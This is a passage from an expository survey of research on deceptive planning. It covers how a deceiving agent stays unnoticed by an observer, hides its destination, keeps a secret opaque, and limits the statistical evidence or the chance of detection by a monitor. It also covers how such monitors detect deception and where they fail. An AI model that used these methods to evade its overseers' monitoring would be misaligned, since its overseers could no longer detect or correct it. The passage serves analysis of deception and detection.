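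The value of deception in the soccer game, multiplied by 100, ranges from 0 to 72.289, depending on the starting position. The deceiver gains more when the mark starts with the ball. In one position, the mark thinks it is certain to win by moving left, but the deceiver makes its two-cell move into the same cell and gets an even chance of taking the ball.

Shi and colleagues describe the largest gain as a rise of nearly 70 percent in the chance of winning, which may overstate it. Their planning problem counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a deceiver that turned losses into wins would raise its expected score by 0.72 if its probability of winning rose by only 36 percentage points.

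The deceiver did up to 46.564 points worse against a mark that notices the switch immediately than against one that detects it slowly. In some positions, then, much of the deceiver's gain comes from the time the mark needs to become confident that anything has changed.

The deceiver may also be wrong about the mark's threshold. When Shi and colleagues tested the plan made for a threshold of 2 against marks with thresholds of 1, 5, 8 and 12, the deceiver lost at most 3.5 points from any starting position. It is odd that the deceiver lost anything against the three higher thresholds, since slower detection should only help it. The scoring could explain this. A defeat before detection counts as −1, but after detection the deceiver receives its equilibrium payoff, which is never negative as defined. Early detection can therefore look better than it is.

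The mark can detect the deception well before it sees the hidden action. In a variation with walls across the field, the deceiver can walk through one of them, which the mark doesn't know. The mark waits in the top row to intercept the deceiver, but the deceiver heads for the bottom corridor from the first move. The mark can immediately tell that the deceiver isn't playing the expected strategy, but it doesn't find out about the passage until the deceiver uses it.

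The same question of timing arises when play is continuous. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026), the deceiver is one of two types, for example fast or slow. The mark knows the probability of each type and can see how the deceiver moves, but not how much effort the movement takes. A fast deceiver can therefore pass for a slow one by holding back.

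Milzman and Maity prove that any equilibrium in their model has two phases. Both types of deceiver first move identically, and then each plays openly according to its true type. The planning problem therefore reduces to choosing a single number, the time of revelation. In a pursuit game where the players' control advantages change over time, they find cases in which the best time is neither the start nor the end. However, their equilibrium describes a plan made before the deceiver knows its own type. Once it knows, it might prefer to break the plan, a possibility they leave for later work. Like the conjuror's audience, the mark in this model knows that the deceiver may be hiding something, and the only thing it doesn't know is the deceiver's type.

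### A mark that guesses the deceiver's task

A mark that knows it lacks information can still learn the wrong things. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives*, a robot must visit regions A and C of a grid without entering B before C. The mark tries to stop it by placing a trap in one of four cells, and can move the trap at every step. The mark knows that it doesn't know the robot's task, so it watches the robot and tries to guess which region the robot is heading for.

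At any time, the mark has a single guess about whether the robot's goal is A, B or C. It places the trap where the trap would do most to stop a robot with that goal, and uses CUSUM scores over a short window of recent moves to decide when to change its guess. The robot knows this procedure. Its planner tracks the robot's position, its progress on the task, the recent moves and the mark's guess, which makes the problem a Markov decision process with the robot as the only player. The robot can choose moves partly for their effect on where the mark will put the trap next.

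The robot completes its task 97.23 percent of the time with this strategy, compared with 33.55 percent when the mark knows the whole task and both players play their equilibrium strategies.

The difference comes partly from the mark considering just one next destination at a time, so it could never learn the full task, even if the robot made no effort to hide it. Li and colleagues don't report how often a robot that ignored the mark's guesses would succeed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deception from that of the mark's narrow range of guesses.

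In a second grid, the mark has to wait before it can move the trap again. The robot's success rate rises as the wait grows from zero to three steps because, much as with the hidden sensor, the mark may guess correctly but be unable to act in time.

The robot's plan depends on its model of how the mark guesses, so Li and colleagues also have the robot check that model by comparing the mark's trap placements with the predicted ones, using a statistical test at the 5 percent level. In their demonstration, the mark behaves as predicted for four steps and then places traps at random. The robot detects the change at the seventh step. A detected mismatch means the deception may no longer be working, but it doesn't show what the mark now believes.

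## Why unawareness is harder to guarantee

Any deceiver has to reach its goal, but a non-revealing deceiver also has to keep everything the mark sees consistent with the mark's picture of the situation. Fu's definition consists of these two requirements, so any strategy that satisfies it is also an ordinary winning strategy, but many ordinary winning strategies fail the second requirement. Against a given mark, requiring unawareness can therefore shrink the deceiver's winning region but never enlarge it.

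Keeping the mark unaware can rule out many of the intruder's starting positions. In Fu's 25-cell grid, the intruder wants to reach cell 4. If it didn't care about being noticed and ignored the honest user's goal, the movement rules would let it be certain of getting there from fifteen cells. Eight of these are the cells from which an honest user can also be certain of finishing. The other seven are on the right-hand side of the grid and include both cells next to the intruder's target. An agent starting in any of those seven fails the mark's check after one step, so the need to stay unnoticed rules them out even against the weakest sensors, and precise sensors that also show actions rule out the other eight.

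In the decoy games, the mark's false belief let deceivers that stayed unnoticed win from more states than they could have won from openly. In the eight-state game, that belief added state 4 to the deceiver's winning region, but the stealth requirement kept state 3 out. State 3 would also be a winning state if the deceiver were free to make the strange move from 3 to 4 and the mark ignored it.

### How long the mark must stay unaware

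A planner also has to decide when discovery stops mattering. There are three natural choices:

- The mark stays unaware until it can no longer stop the deceiver. Kulkarni and colleagues use this version in the eight-state game.
- The mark stays unaware until the deceiver has reached its goal, which is what Fu requires.
- The mark never finds out.

Each is stricter than the one before, as three of the small games used so far show. The table gives the longest-lasting deceptions available to a deceiver that also wins with probability one.

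| The mark can stay unaware | Four-state game (hidden action) | Six-state graph (partial view) | Eight-state game (wrong goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| until it can no longer stop the deceiver | yes | yes | yes |
| until the deceiver reaches its goal | no | yes | yes |
| for ever | no | no | yes |

In the four-state game, the mark can't stop the deceiver once play reaches s1, but the winning move from there is the private action a1, which the mark sees.

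The same thing happens in every game where the mark sees all moves and is wrong only about which actions the deceiver has. Suppose the mark starts in a state it considers safe and the deceiver uses only actions the mark knows. Play then follows the rules of the mark's perceptual game, so the mark's moves keep play in the region it considers safe. The goal lies outside that region, so the deceiver can win only by using a private action, which the mark will see. A deceiver that had to stay unnoticed up to and including its winning move would therefore gain nothing from its private actions.

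This argument depends on the mark seeing the actions. Kulkarni and Fu suggest that the deceiver might use a private action without revealing it if the game had chance moves and the mark saw only the resulting states, because the mark could attribute the result to an action it already knew about.

In the eight-state game, the mark is wrong about the goal instead. When play reaches state 5, the deceiver has won, but the mark still thinks it is keeping the deceiver away from state 2. Since the mark believes the deceiver is losing, it finds all the deceiver's later moves equally sensible. It will never notice the deception unless it learns what happened from outside the game.

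In the six-state graph, which falls between the two, the mark discovers the deception one step after the intruder reaches f1.

Fu doesn't treat permanent unawareness, but a small change to the method would cover it. The planner would first find all the combinations of position and belief set from which the deceiver can keep the belief set from ever becoming empty. It would then count the target as reached only in those combinations. In the six-state graph, no combination that includes f1 qualifies, so the deceiver has no strategy for winning and staying unnoticed permanently. In the version where action a can fail at state 4, the combination of f1 and {4} qualifies, so the deceiver has such a strategy. Requiring permanent unawareness adds little to the calculation and mainly leaves fewer places where the deceiver can safely finish.

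### One unlucky outcome is enough

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the same strategy can produce many different histories, and Fu's definition requires every one of them to look like an honest user's.

A deceiver that has bad luck on the way to its target can often go back and try again, and if it can keep trying, it may still reach it with probability one. But it can't undo exposure, because once the mark's belief set becomes empty, it stays empty.

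A small change to the six-state graph illustrates this. Suppose that action b at state 3 leads to f1 99.9 percent of the time, and otherwise to a new state, 5, which looks like no other state and leads back to 3. An intruder that doesn't mind being noticed can take b again whenever this happens, so it still reaches f1 with probability one. But an honest user never takes b at state 3, which is the only way to get to state 5, so a mark that sees an agent there knows that the agent isn't honest. Since the intruder can't reach f1 unnoticed without taking b at state 3, it no longer has a non-revealing strategy, although it had one that always worked before the change. Its best plan now goes unnoticed 99.9 percent of the time, but under the definition this is no different from a plan that always fails.

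A chance of one in a billion would have the same effect, because the definition ignores the size of probabilities. This helped the deceiver earlier, when the mark had to accept twenty slips in a row as honest behavior. Here it works against the deceiver, because the mere possibility of a very unlikely accident makes the plan fail.

### When the deceiver is wrong about the mark

A proof that the mark will notice nothing depends on what the mark can sense and what it considers honest behavior. If the deceiver is unsure of either, its strategy has to pass every check the mark might use.

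Keeping every possible mark unaware is easy if one of them sees everything the others see and reasons in the same way. Fu's lemma covers such a case, in which one mark sees actions and the other doesn't. The deceiver can plan for the better-informed mark and ignore the other.

Often, though, each mark has a strength that the other lacks. In the original six-state graph, imagine one mark that sees actions but lets users take as long as they like. Imagine another that can't see actions but has a clock, and expects an honest user to have left states 2 and 3 after two moves. The intruder has two basic plans:

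| Intruder's plan | Mark that sees actions | Mark with a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Take b twice, going from 1 to 3 to f1 | exposed | unnoticed |
| Take a until it reaches 3, then take b | unnoticed | exposed |

As before, only the second plan fools the mark that sees actions. But that plan needs at least two moves to create doubt about where the agent is, so the agent is still at 2 or 3 when time runs out. Each mark can be fooled, but no plan fools both. Tossing a coin to choose between the plans doesn't help, because either mark would then catch the intruder half the time.

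Each additional possible detector gives the deceiver another test to pass, but the mark's uncertainty about honest users makes deception easier. Fu expects an intruder to do better when there are several kinds of normal user and the mark doesn't know which kind it is watching. This is very plausible, because the mark can conclude that something is wrong only when the behavior fits none of those kinds, so each added kind gives the intruder another way to pass as normal.

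How much a wrong model hurts the deceiver also depends on the deceiver's goal. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, list three things a deceiver may not know: what the mark currently believes, how its beliefs change, and how they affect the deceiver's reward. In their main example, robbers head for one of three banks. The police know the three banks but not which one is the target. At each step, the police keep their current guess with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, they switch to a bank that the robbers got closer to with their last move, choosing at random if there are several and keeping their guess if there are none. The robbers earn 10 points for each step they spend at their target bank while the guess is wrong, and lose 10 for each step there while it is right.

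Robbers who knew that p was 0.1 and could see the police's guesses earned about 3.9 points per step on average. Those who knew only that p was between 0.05 and 0.2, and planned for the worst case, still earned about 3.5. Ornik and Topcu also tested robbers who planned for p = 0.1 when the true value was different. The loss was small for errors up to about 0.1 and became clear beyond that. Robbers who could not see the guesses earned less than those who did not know p, but still did far better than if they had gone straight to the bank and stayed there, which loses 10 points per step in the long run.

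These robbers can tolerate errors because they don't need to stay undetected. When the police guess correctly, the robbers leave, walk towards another bank until the police change their minds, and come back. This works every time because the police have no memory of earlier rounds. If the robbers are wrong about p, they leave or return at slightly the wrong moment and lose a few points. An intruder that must stay unnoticed can't tolerate such errors. If it wrongly thinks the mark can't see actions and takes b twice, it is certain to be exposed, even though the plan was certain to go unnoticed under its assumption.

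Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their results on the eight-state game. Their proofs assume that the mark looks only for moves that a rational player wouldn't make. They suggest that if the mark could also recognize a decoy by interacting with it, the deceiver might have to keep the mark away from decoys to stay stealthy. The deceiver could do that if the decoys were only there to mislead, but not if its goal is to get the mark into one.

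### The size of the calculation

Even with the right model, a planner may not be able to carry out the calculation. When the mark sees only part of what happens, the planner has to keep track of the true state and of the mark's belief set. A set of n states has 2ⁿ subsets, so there can be up to n × 2ⁿ combinations. For a system with 20 states, this is

20 × 2²⁰ = 20,971,520,

and one more state raises it to about 44 million. The time needed to solve the enlarged process is polynomial in its size, as Fu points out, and therefore exponential in the size of the original system. If the deceiver has to pass the checks of two different marks, it needs a belief set for each, and the limit for 20 states rises to about 22 trillion.

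A mark that sees every move is much easier to track, because it always knows which state the system is in. The table compares the upper limits for a system with 20 states.

| The mark | What the planner tracks besides the current state | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| sees every move but is wrong about the goal | whether the deceiver has reached its goal, in truth and in the mark's view | 80 |
| sees every move but doesn't know five of the deceiver's actions | which of the five the mark has learned about | 640 |
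| sees only part of what happens | the belief set | 20,971,520 |

The second row also grows exponentially, but with the number of private actions rather than the number of states, and it can be much smaller in practice. In Kulkarni and Fu's capture-the-flag game, five private actions could give the mark 32 different pictures of the game, but only four can arise because the mark learns about all the jumps at once. Tracking those four raised the number of states by less than half, to 9,423 in one version of the game and 6,965 in the other.

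When the mark sees everything, the solution time is also modest. Kulkarni and colleagues report that it is linear in the size of the combined graph for sure winning and polynomial for almost-sure winning. In later work on decoy placement, they give the time for almost-sure winning as the square of the total number of states and moves. For the cat and the mouse, this is on the order of 400 million steps for each placement of decoys, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

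The exponential limit for partial observation is a worst case, and Fu's examples fell far below it. The grid has 25 cells, so there could be about 839 million combinations of position and belief set, even ignoring the sensors' changing state. The program built between 359 and 1,339, and took less than half a second on a laptop.

Much of this saving comes from how few places an honest user can be. The mark expects a user to stay where it is certain to win. In the grid, that means only nine cells, including the user's goal, so there are at most 2⁹, or 512, belief sets instead of 2²⁵. The sensors reduce this number further by ruling out some combinations. A building where employees can safely go almost anywhere would offer no such saving, and it would also give an intruder the widest range of honest behavior to imitate. The small number of belief sets in the grid is therefore weak evidence of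 how the method would perform in such a building.

### Harder to satisfy but sometimes easier to analyse

Although requiring unawareness makes deception harder to guarantee, it simplified the problem that Gharesifard and Cortés studied, because the mark's graph of sensible moves stays fixed until the deceiving action. That graph contains no cycles, so the deceiver can search it efficiently for the best route to a launching point. Without the requirement, every surprising move can produce a different graph. In the example with fifty outcomes, the deceiver can choose among nine other actions on each turn. A plan with five surprising moves could therefore lead to as many as 9⁵, or 59,049, different graphs, before the planner considers the mark's replies.

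The stealth requirement has the opposite effect on Fu's problem. Without it, the planner could ignore the mark's beliefs and solve the original process, with its n states. The mark in this model only watches, so its beliefs matter only when the intruder has to avoid exposure. In the other model, the purpose of the deception is to change the mark's belief, so the planner has to track that belief with or without the requirement. Stealth keeps the belief from changing too soon.

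Most real marks would act on discovering a deception. A defender that discovered an intruder would probably lock it out, and an intruder that discovered a honeypot might leave or start testing every other machine. A planner that permits early discovery has to predict such reactions. Kulkarni and colleagues require stealth in their work on placing decoys because they expect a mark that has discovered the deception to behave in complex ways, and modelling that behavior is outside the paper's scope. They note that stealth isn't necessary in some applications, such as interaction between people and robots, but that the model would then have to describe how the mark learns about the decoys.

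Kulkarni and Fu do include discovery, but only by assuming that the deceiver knows how the mark will interpret each new action. A deceiver that stays unnoticed doesn't need this knowledge, because it only has to predict a mark that still holds its original beliefs.

The deceiver's other guarantees thus also depend on its staying unnoticed. In the eight-state game, for instance, a mark that had learned the truth by state 4 would move to state 3 and stop the deceiver. If a real mark notices something that the mark in the model would have missed, the deceiver can lose both its guarantee of going unnoticed and its guarantee of winning.

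## Weaker requirements: ambiguity, opacity and a small chance of detection

Many deceivers don't need the mark to be unaware of the deception. Suppose a convoy is taking a politician to one of five places, and an assassin is waiting to learn which. The convoy is safe as long as the assassin can't work out the destination in time, even if the assassin knows that the driver is trying to mislead pursuers. Much of the research on deceptive planning concerns aims like this, and readers can easily mistake its results for results about unawareness.

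### Hiding the destination

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), use the convoy to introduce their problem. Their mark has a map, knows the possible destinations and sees every move. It expects travellers to be efficient. For a deceiver that started at s and is now at n, it calculates for each destination g

cost(n, g) − cost(s, g),

where cost(n, g) is the length of the shortest route from n to g. The lower the result, the more probable the destination. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), give a formula for the exact probabilities, in which the probability of g is proportional to e raised to the power of minus this difference.

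A step is *deceptive* if the mark considers some false destination at least as probable as the true one, and *truthful* otherwise. Since the mark sees everything, every trip ends with truthful steps. The deceiver wants the last deceptive step to be as close to the destination as possible.

Consider a city with a square street grid. The true destination R is six blocks north and four blocks east of the start, and a false destination F is six blocks north and four blocks west. Both are ten blocks away. The deceiver could simply go north for six blocks and then turn east. Or it could go north, turn west until it is one block from F, and then come back and go on to R, which takes sixteen blocks. On this detour, the mark's beliefs change as follows:

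| Position | Blocks travelled | Distance to R | Distance to F | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Six blocks north | 6 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| One block from F | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Back at the turning | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| One block east of it | 13 | 3 | 5 | 88% |

On both routes, the last deceptive step is at the turning, four blocks from R. No route can do better. Within a certain radius of R, the mark must consider R the most probable destination, and with one false destination that radius is half of

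cost(R, F) + cost(s, R) − cost(s, F),

which here is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4 blocks.

Masters and Sardina rate a route by how far the deceiver gets before the deception ends, how few truthful steps it takes, and how strongly the mark favours the false destination. The two routes tie on the first two measures, and the detour does better on the third. The rating does not penalise the detour for looking strange.

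The detour hides the destination but makes the attempt to hide it obvious. When the deceiver returns to the turning, the mark gives each destination a probability of 50 percent, as it would if the deceiver had come straight there, because the formula uses only the starting point and the current position. But someone heading efficiently for F wouldn't turn back one block short of it, and someone heading efficiently for R wouldn't have gone west. A mark that compared the whole route with efficient trips would know from the first step back that something was wrong, though it still wouldn't know where the deceiver was going.

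The simpler route avoids both harms. It is a shortest route to R, and until the turning it is also a shortest route to F. The deceiver can hide the destination and look innocent at the same time here because the trips to R and F share their first six blocks. If F were south of the start, the deceiver would have to choose between these two aims from the first step.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines a score that does reflect the detour. For each possible goal, this *irrationality measure* adds up how far each move falls short of the best move, and the smallest total is the score. With a reward of −1 per block and no discounting, an efficient trip scores 1. The detour scores 7 by the time the deceiver is back at the turning, because the deceiver has wasted six blocks whichever destination it wants. Liu and colleagues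 use the measure to produce confusing behavior, but a mark could use it to detect such behavior.

A mark that expects inefficient movement is hard to mislead about the deceiver's destination, but it would also find nothing odd about a detour. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) includes a parameter for how inefficient the mark expects the deceiver to be. When the mark expects nearly random movement, no route changes its beliefs about the destination much, so the best plan is to go straight there.

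Time limits also affect the deceiver's route. In a simulation of Manhattan traffic by Savas and colleagues, the deceiver needed at least an 80 percent chance of arriving on time. When it had 40 minutes, it drove towards the false destination first, but when it had 30, it took a shortest route.

More recent planners still treat hiding the goal as a separate objective. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) sums two penalties with adjustable weights, one for failing to approach the true goal and one for failing to deceive in relation to false goals. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, consider a mark that can learn from earlier trips.

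### What experimenters asked the marks

Savas and colleagues tested deceptive routes on people in two online studies. In the first, 320 participants each saw part of one route on a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two possible goals. There were four ways of planning the route:

- the planner that Savas and colleagues had developed, which finds the best deceptive route on the whole map;
- Masters and Sardina's method of visiting a false goal first;
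- an older method that starts from the shortest route and improves it by small changes;
- the shortest route itself.

Participants saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the route, with 20 people for each combination of planner and length. They said which goal they thought the agent was heading for and how confident they were.

The new planner and the method of visiting a false goal first both misled people significantly more than the other two. The new planner produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route and twice as many as the method of small changes. Participants generally guessed wrong when they saw up to half of these more deceptive routes, while the method of small changes gave the true goal away after the first quarter. (The analysis of variance printed for this study has degrees of freedom that fit three planners and 240 people, which is the design of the second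 study, so some of its figures may be in the wrong place.)

In the second study, 240 participants named the most likely and second most likely of four possible goals. Visiting the nearest false goal first gave the same route as taking the shortest path, and the new planner was clearly more deceptive. The new planner didn't differ significantly from the method of small changes on people's first guesses, but it did when Savas and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if both guesses missed the true goal.

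Savas and colleagues did not ask participants in either study whether they had noticed any deception. A person who saw 90 percent of a route that went up to one goal and then turned away may well have recognized a trick, but the answers would not show it. A wrong guess also does not prove that the person suspected nothing. The studies measure how well the routes hid the goal, which is what the researchers set out to test.

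Masters and colleagues come closer to measuring suspicion. They showed 30 people 15 videos each, in which an agent pursued one of several goals, some of them dangerous. Participants could press a "Suspicious" button at any time, after which they could also stop the agent, or they could press "Safe" to end the video. The agent either took an efficient route or behaved in one of three ways designed to raise suspicion:

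- *obfuscation*, which keeps a dangerous goal and some other goal about equally probable;
- *loitering*, which means pausing or wandering near a dangerous goal;
- *deception*, which keeps some other goal at least as probable as the real one, using detours.

All three drew significantly more suspicion than the efficient routes. Obfuscation and deception often delayed suspicion even when the agent came close to a dangerous goal, while loitering looked suspicious for the longest time.

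This is fairly good evidence that people respond to odd routes, not just to the goal that a route seems to favour. But the experiment invited suspicion by offering a button for it and warning that some goals were dangerous, and most people watching a pedestrian have had no such warning. The button also registered only suspicion of harm, so viewers who thought the agent was hiding something harmless couldn't report it.

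### Keeping a fact secret

*Opacity* is a requirement from the study of secrecy in automated systems. A fact about a run of the system is opaque if every run in which it is true looks the same to the mark as some run in which it is false. The mark can then never confirm that the fact is true.

For example, a corridor might lead only to a vault and a records room, both closed to visitors. A camera covers the corridor's entrance but not the doors. When an intruder enters, the guard can't tell whether he has gone to the vault, because a trip to the records room would look the same. "The intruder is in the vault" is opaque, but the guard still knows that there is an intruder.

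Now suppose the corridor also leads to a public toilet. An innocent visitor could produce the same pictures, so the guard may take the intruder for one. Non-revealing deception needs an innocent explanation like this. For opacity, the alternative can be another crime, as long as the particular fact is false in it.

Fu's condition that an honest user could have produced every possible observation is a form of opacity where the hidden fact is that the agent isn't an honest user. Even then, the guard may have good reason to suspect the intruder without being certain.

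Liu and colleagues study a less demanding kind of secrecy, in which the mark need not think that the agent is being open. The mark knows a list of reward functions, each describing what the agent might want, and tries to work out which one the agent is following. They measure success by the probability the mark gives to the true reward function, whereas opacity either holds or doesn't.

Liu and colleagues told all 69 participants in their experiment that the agent might try to hide its destination. Participants saw the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a route and estimated how likely each possible destination was. Overall, deceptive routes made the true destination harder to identify. However, when there were three possible destinations and participants had seen 75 percent of the route, they did slightly better on one type of deceptive route than on honest ones. Liu and colleagues attributed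 this difference of less than three percentage points to noise.

Honest routes misled people as well. After a quarter of the route, accuracy was close to chance, and participants on average rated a false destination as more likely than the true one. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected a bluff and so discounted the destination the agent seemed to be approaching. They may be right, but guessing could produce the same result. The score is the highest probability given to any false destination minus the probability given to the true one. Someone who picks one of three destinations at random, with complete confidence, scores 1 two times in three and −1 otherwise, for an average of one third in favour of the false destinations. A comparison group given no warning would have helped to separate the two explanations.

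### Detection as a statistical test

A mark that watches a partly random process can rarely be certain whether it is being deceived, so it must decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm about an honest player, and a *miss* is a failure to raise one about a deceiver. Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both, the mark needs more or better observations.

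Suppose that an honest player tosses a fair coin, while a deceiver tosses one that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The mark sees the tosses and wants to know which coin it is watching. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely with the deceiver's coin as with a fair one, and a tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. The mark multiplies these numbers to get the *likelihood ratio*. After six heads and four tails it is

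1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22,

which is hardly any evidence at all.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average evidence per observation when the deceiver is playing, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If Q(x) is the probability that the deceiver produces observation x, and P(x) is the probability that an honest player does, then

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

For the two coins, this is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020. The tosses are independent, so the evidence from each can be added, and the total for ten tosses is about 0.20 on average.

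The divergence limits what any test can do. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that after n tosses, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least

1 − √(nD/2).

For ten tosses this is about 0.68. The best actual test, which raises the alarm at six heads or more, has a total of about 0.74. A mark that ignored the coin and guessed would have a total of 1, so watching ten tosses helps it very little.

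Longer observation makes a large difference:

| Tosses | Heads needed for an alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 100 | 56 | 14% | 18% |
| 385 | 209 | about 5% | about 1% |

After 385 tosses of the deceiver's coin, the typical likelihood ratio is about 2,300 to 1. The number of extra heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. In ten tosses, the deceiver's coin gives one extra head on average, and the standard deviation for a fair coin is 1.6 heads. In 385 tosses, the average is 38.5 extra heads and the standard deviation is 9.8. A mark that keeps counting will eventually detect any fixed bias, however small.

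A deceiver has to deviate less to stay hidden for longer. When the bias is small, the divergence is roughly twice the square of the bias, so each toss of a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time provides about a hundredth as much evidence of the bias as a toss of the 60 percent coin. A thousand tosses of the 51 percent coin are therefore about as hard to tell from honest play as ten tosses of the 60 percent coin. But the deceiver gains only ten extra heads in those thousand tosses, or one per hundred, compared with one per ten with the 60 percent coin.

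The belief-set check from Fu's model would never catch either coin, since a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails.

### Limits on the evidence and on the risk

*Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) builds the divergence into a planning problem. As Ma and colleagues describe it, a supervisor gives an agent a policy to follow, but the agent has a secret task. Among the policies that complete the secret task with at least a required probability, the agent chooses one that diverges as little as possible from the supervisor's policy. The supervisor may still detect the deception, but on average each run provides as little evidence as the secret task allows. If the agent repeats the task, the evidence accumulates as it did with the coin.

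Ma and colleagues study a deceiver that maximizes its reward while keeping the probability that a likelihood-ratio test detects it below a chosen level. The mark knows an honest user's exact strategy, including the probability of each action, whereas Fu's mark accepts any strategy that is certain to succeed. As in the soccer game, the mark also knows the deceiver's strategy, which makes the mark harder to fool.

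A plan can satisfy one of the three conditions (a limit on evidence, a limit on detection and Fu's condition) and fail another. Two contrasting examples are 385 tosses of the 60 percent coin and a plan that looks exactly honest, except that one run in a thousand produces an accident that no honest user could have.

| Requirement | Biased coin, 385 tosses | Plan with a rare accident |
|---|---|---|
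| An honest user could have produced every observation | met | not met |
| Small divergence | about 7.8, which is large | infinite |
| At most a 20% chance of detection | not met | met |

The divergence is infinite in the last column because the accident has a positive probability for the deceiver and zero probability for an honest user. Any plan with a finite divergence therefore satisfies Fu's condition. Of these requirements, only a limit on detection lets the deceiver take a small risk of being caught outright. For rare accidents, this limit is weaker than Fu's condition, but it is stricter for small deviations that continue for a long time.

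Ma and colleagues tested their method on a ten-by-ten grid where sensors sometimes miss the agent and its moves may slip sideways. They capped the chance of detection at 20 percent. A deceiver that ignored this limit and maximized its reward would be detected about 99 percent of the time.

| Chance of slipping to each side | Reward without the limit | Reward with the limit | Chance of detection with the limit |
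|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.3 | 16.8% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 5.1 | 8.9% |
| 15% | 4.2 | 3.47 | 8.8% |

The deceiver gave up between 7 and 17 percent of its reward to stay under the limit, a small loss for such a large drop in detection. It gave up the most where the movement was noisiest, even though noise should make deception harder to detect. The search method may partly explain this, because it guarantees at best a local optimum. In the two noisier settings, it stopped at a detection rate of about 9 percent when the limit was 20 percent. A better search might have found a plan that took more risk and earned more.

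The limit holds only if the deceiver has the right model of its surroundings. When Ma and colleagues ran a plan made for a 15 percent slip rate at a 5 percent slip rate, the chance of detection rose to 33 percent. The limit also applies only to a single run. A deceiver that made four independent visits, each with a 16.8 percent risk of detection, would have a 52 percent chance of being caught at least once.

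This test can produce false alarms. The mark raises an alarm when the observations are at least about 20 times as likely under the deceiver's strategy as under the honest one. An honest user can produce a ratio that high in at most one run in 20, so a building with 1,000 honest visitors a day could average up to 50 false alarms daily. If deceivers are rare, most alarms will be about honest people.

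Ma and colleagues also prove that a deceiver with a memory can do better than one that chooses each action only from its current state. Their proof uses another coin-like game, in which honest users choose heads or tails at random and the mark checks only whether the total number of heads is too high or too low. A deceiver that remembers what it has already shown can take that total into account. This advantage depends partly on the mark's choice of test. With the 60 percent coin, the total contains all the useful evidence because every toss has the same bias. But when the deceiver's behavior depends on its past, the order of the observations may also contain evidence, which a mark that only counts heads will miss.

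### Marks that look away and marks that intervene

All these tests assume that the mark collects the evidence it needs. In three papers from 2025, the mark either has limited attention or can do more than watch.

In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) study a supervisor that checks an agent only occasionally. They find that wider gaps between checks weaken detection, because the supervisor gains evidence only when it looks.

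Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, study a mark that can use only some of its sensors at each step. It chooses those that seem most useful for its next decision, given its beliefs. If its beliefs are wrong, it may never choose the sensor that would correct them. People can make the same kind of mistake when they fail to see something obvious because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

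In one example, a defender moves along the top row of an eleven-by-eleven grid, and an attacker tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal position or its vertical position, but not both. It expects the attacker to leave sideways moves until late, so early on it mostly measures the vertical position. An attacker that moves sideways early gains a lot from this:

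| Situation | Defender's average score |
|---|---|
| Both players see everything | −0.894 |
| Limited sensors, attacker behaves as expected | −0.958 |
| Limited sensors, attacker exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

The score is minus the final distance between the players, discounted for time. Limited sensors lower the defender's score very little while the attacker behaves as expected, but the distance roughly triples when the attacker doesn't.

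The defender's mistake comes only partly from where it looks. It sometimes measures the horizontal position correctly but dismisses the reading as noise because it believes the attacker is unlikely to be there. It recovers only slowly, as it uses the horizontal sensor more. If it also kept a running likelihood score, it could notice that it repeatedly got readings it had considered improbable. Karabag and colleagues don't give it such a test, and they assume that the attacker knows what the defender has observed.

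The defender here is unaware of being deceived in much the sense Fu means, but the attacker isn't required to keep it unaware. The attacker does whatever seems to benefit it most at the next step, given the defender's beliefs, and the defender's own habits keep it unaware. In 100 randomly generated games, attackers that exploited the defender's beliefs did better regardless of how the defender chose its sensors, and defenders did better the more sensors they could use.

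Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, return to the traveller with a hidden destination but let the mark block one point on the map. The mark chooses the obstacle it expects to delay the traveller most. Its beliefs about the destination now matter only if they affect this choice. Methods designed for a mark that only watches do poorly, sometimes sending the traveller on long detours to suggest destinations the mark cannot block.

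The timing of the mark's intervention also matters. In each of two grid worlds, Suttle and colleagues found a period when the mark's beliefs changed quickly and an obstacle could do the most harm, from step 1 to step 5 in one and from step 19 to step 30 in the other. If the mark intervened during this period, planning for the intervention generally led to shorter trips than planning for a passive mark. In the second grid, however, keeping the destination ambiguous worked better after step 26. If the mark intervened outside this period, the results were mixed.

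This mark again estimates the destination from the traveller's starting point and current position, so a strange route doesn't make it suspicious. Even if it recognized the trick, it might still not know the destination, like the commanders who don't know which beach to defend.

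## Marks who know that deception is possible

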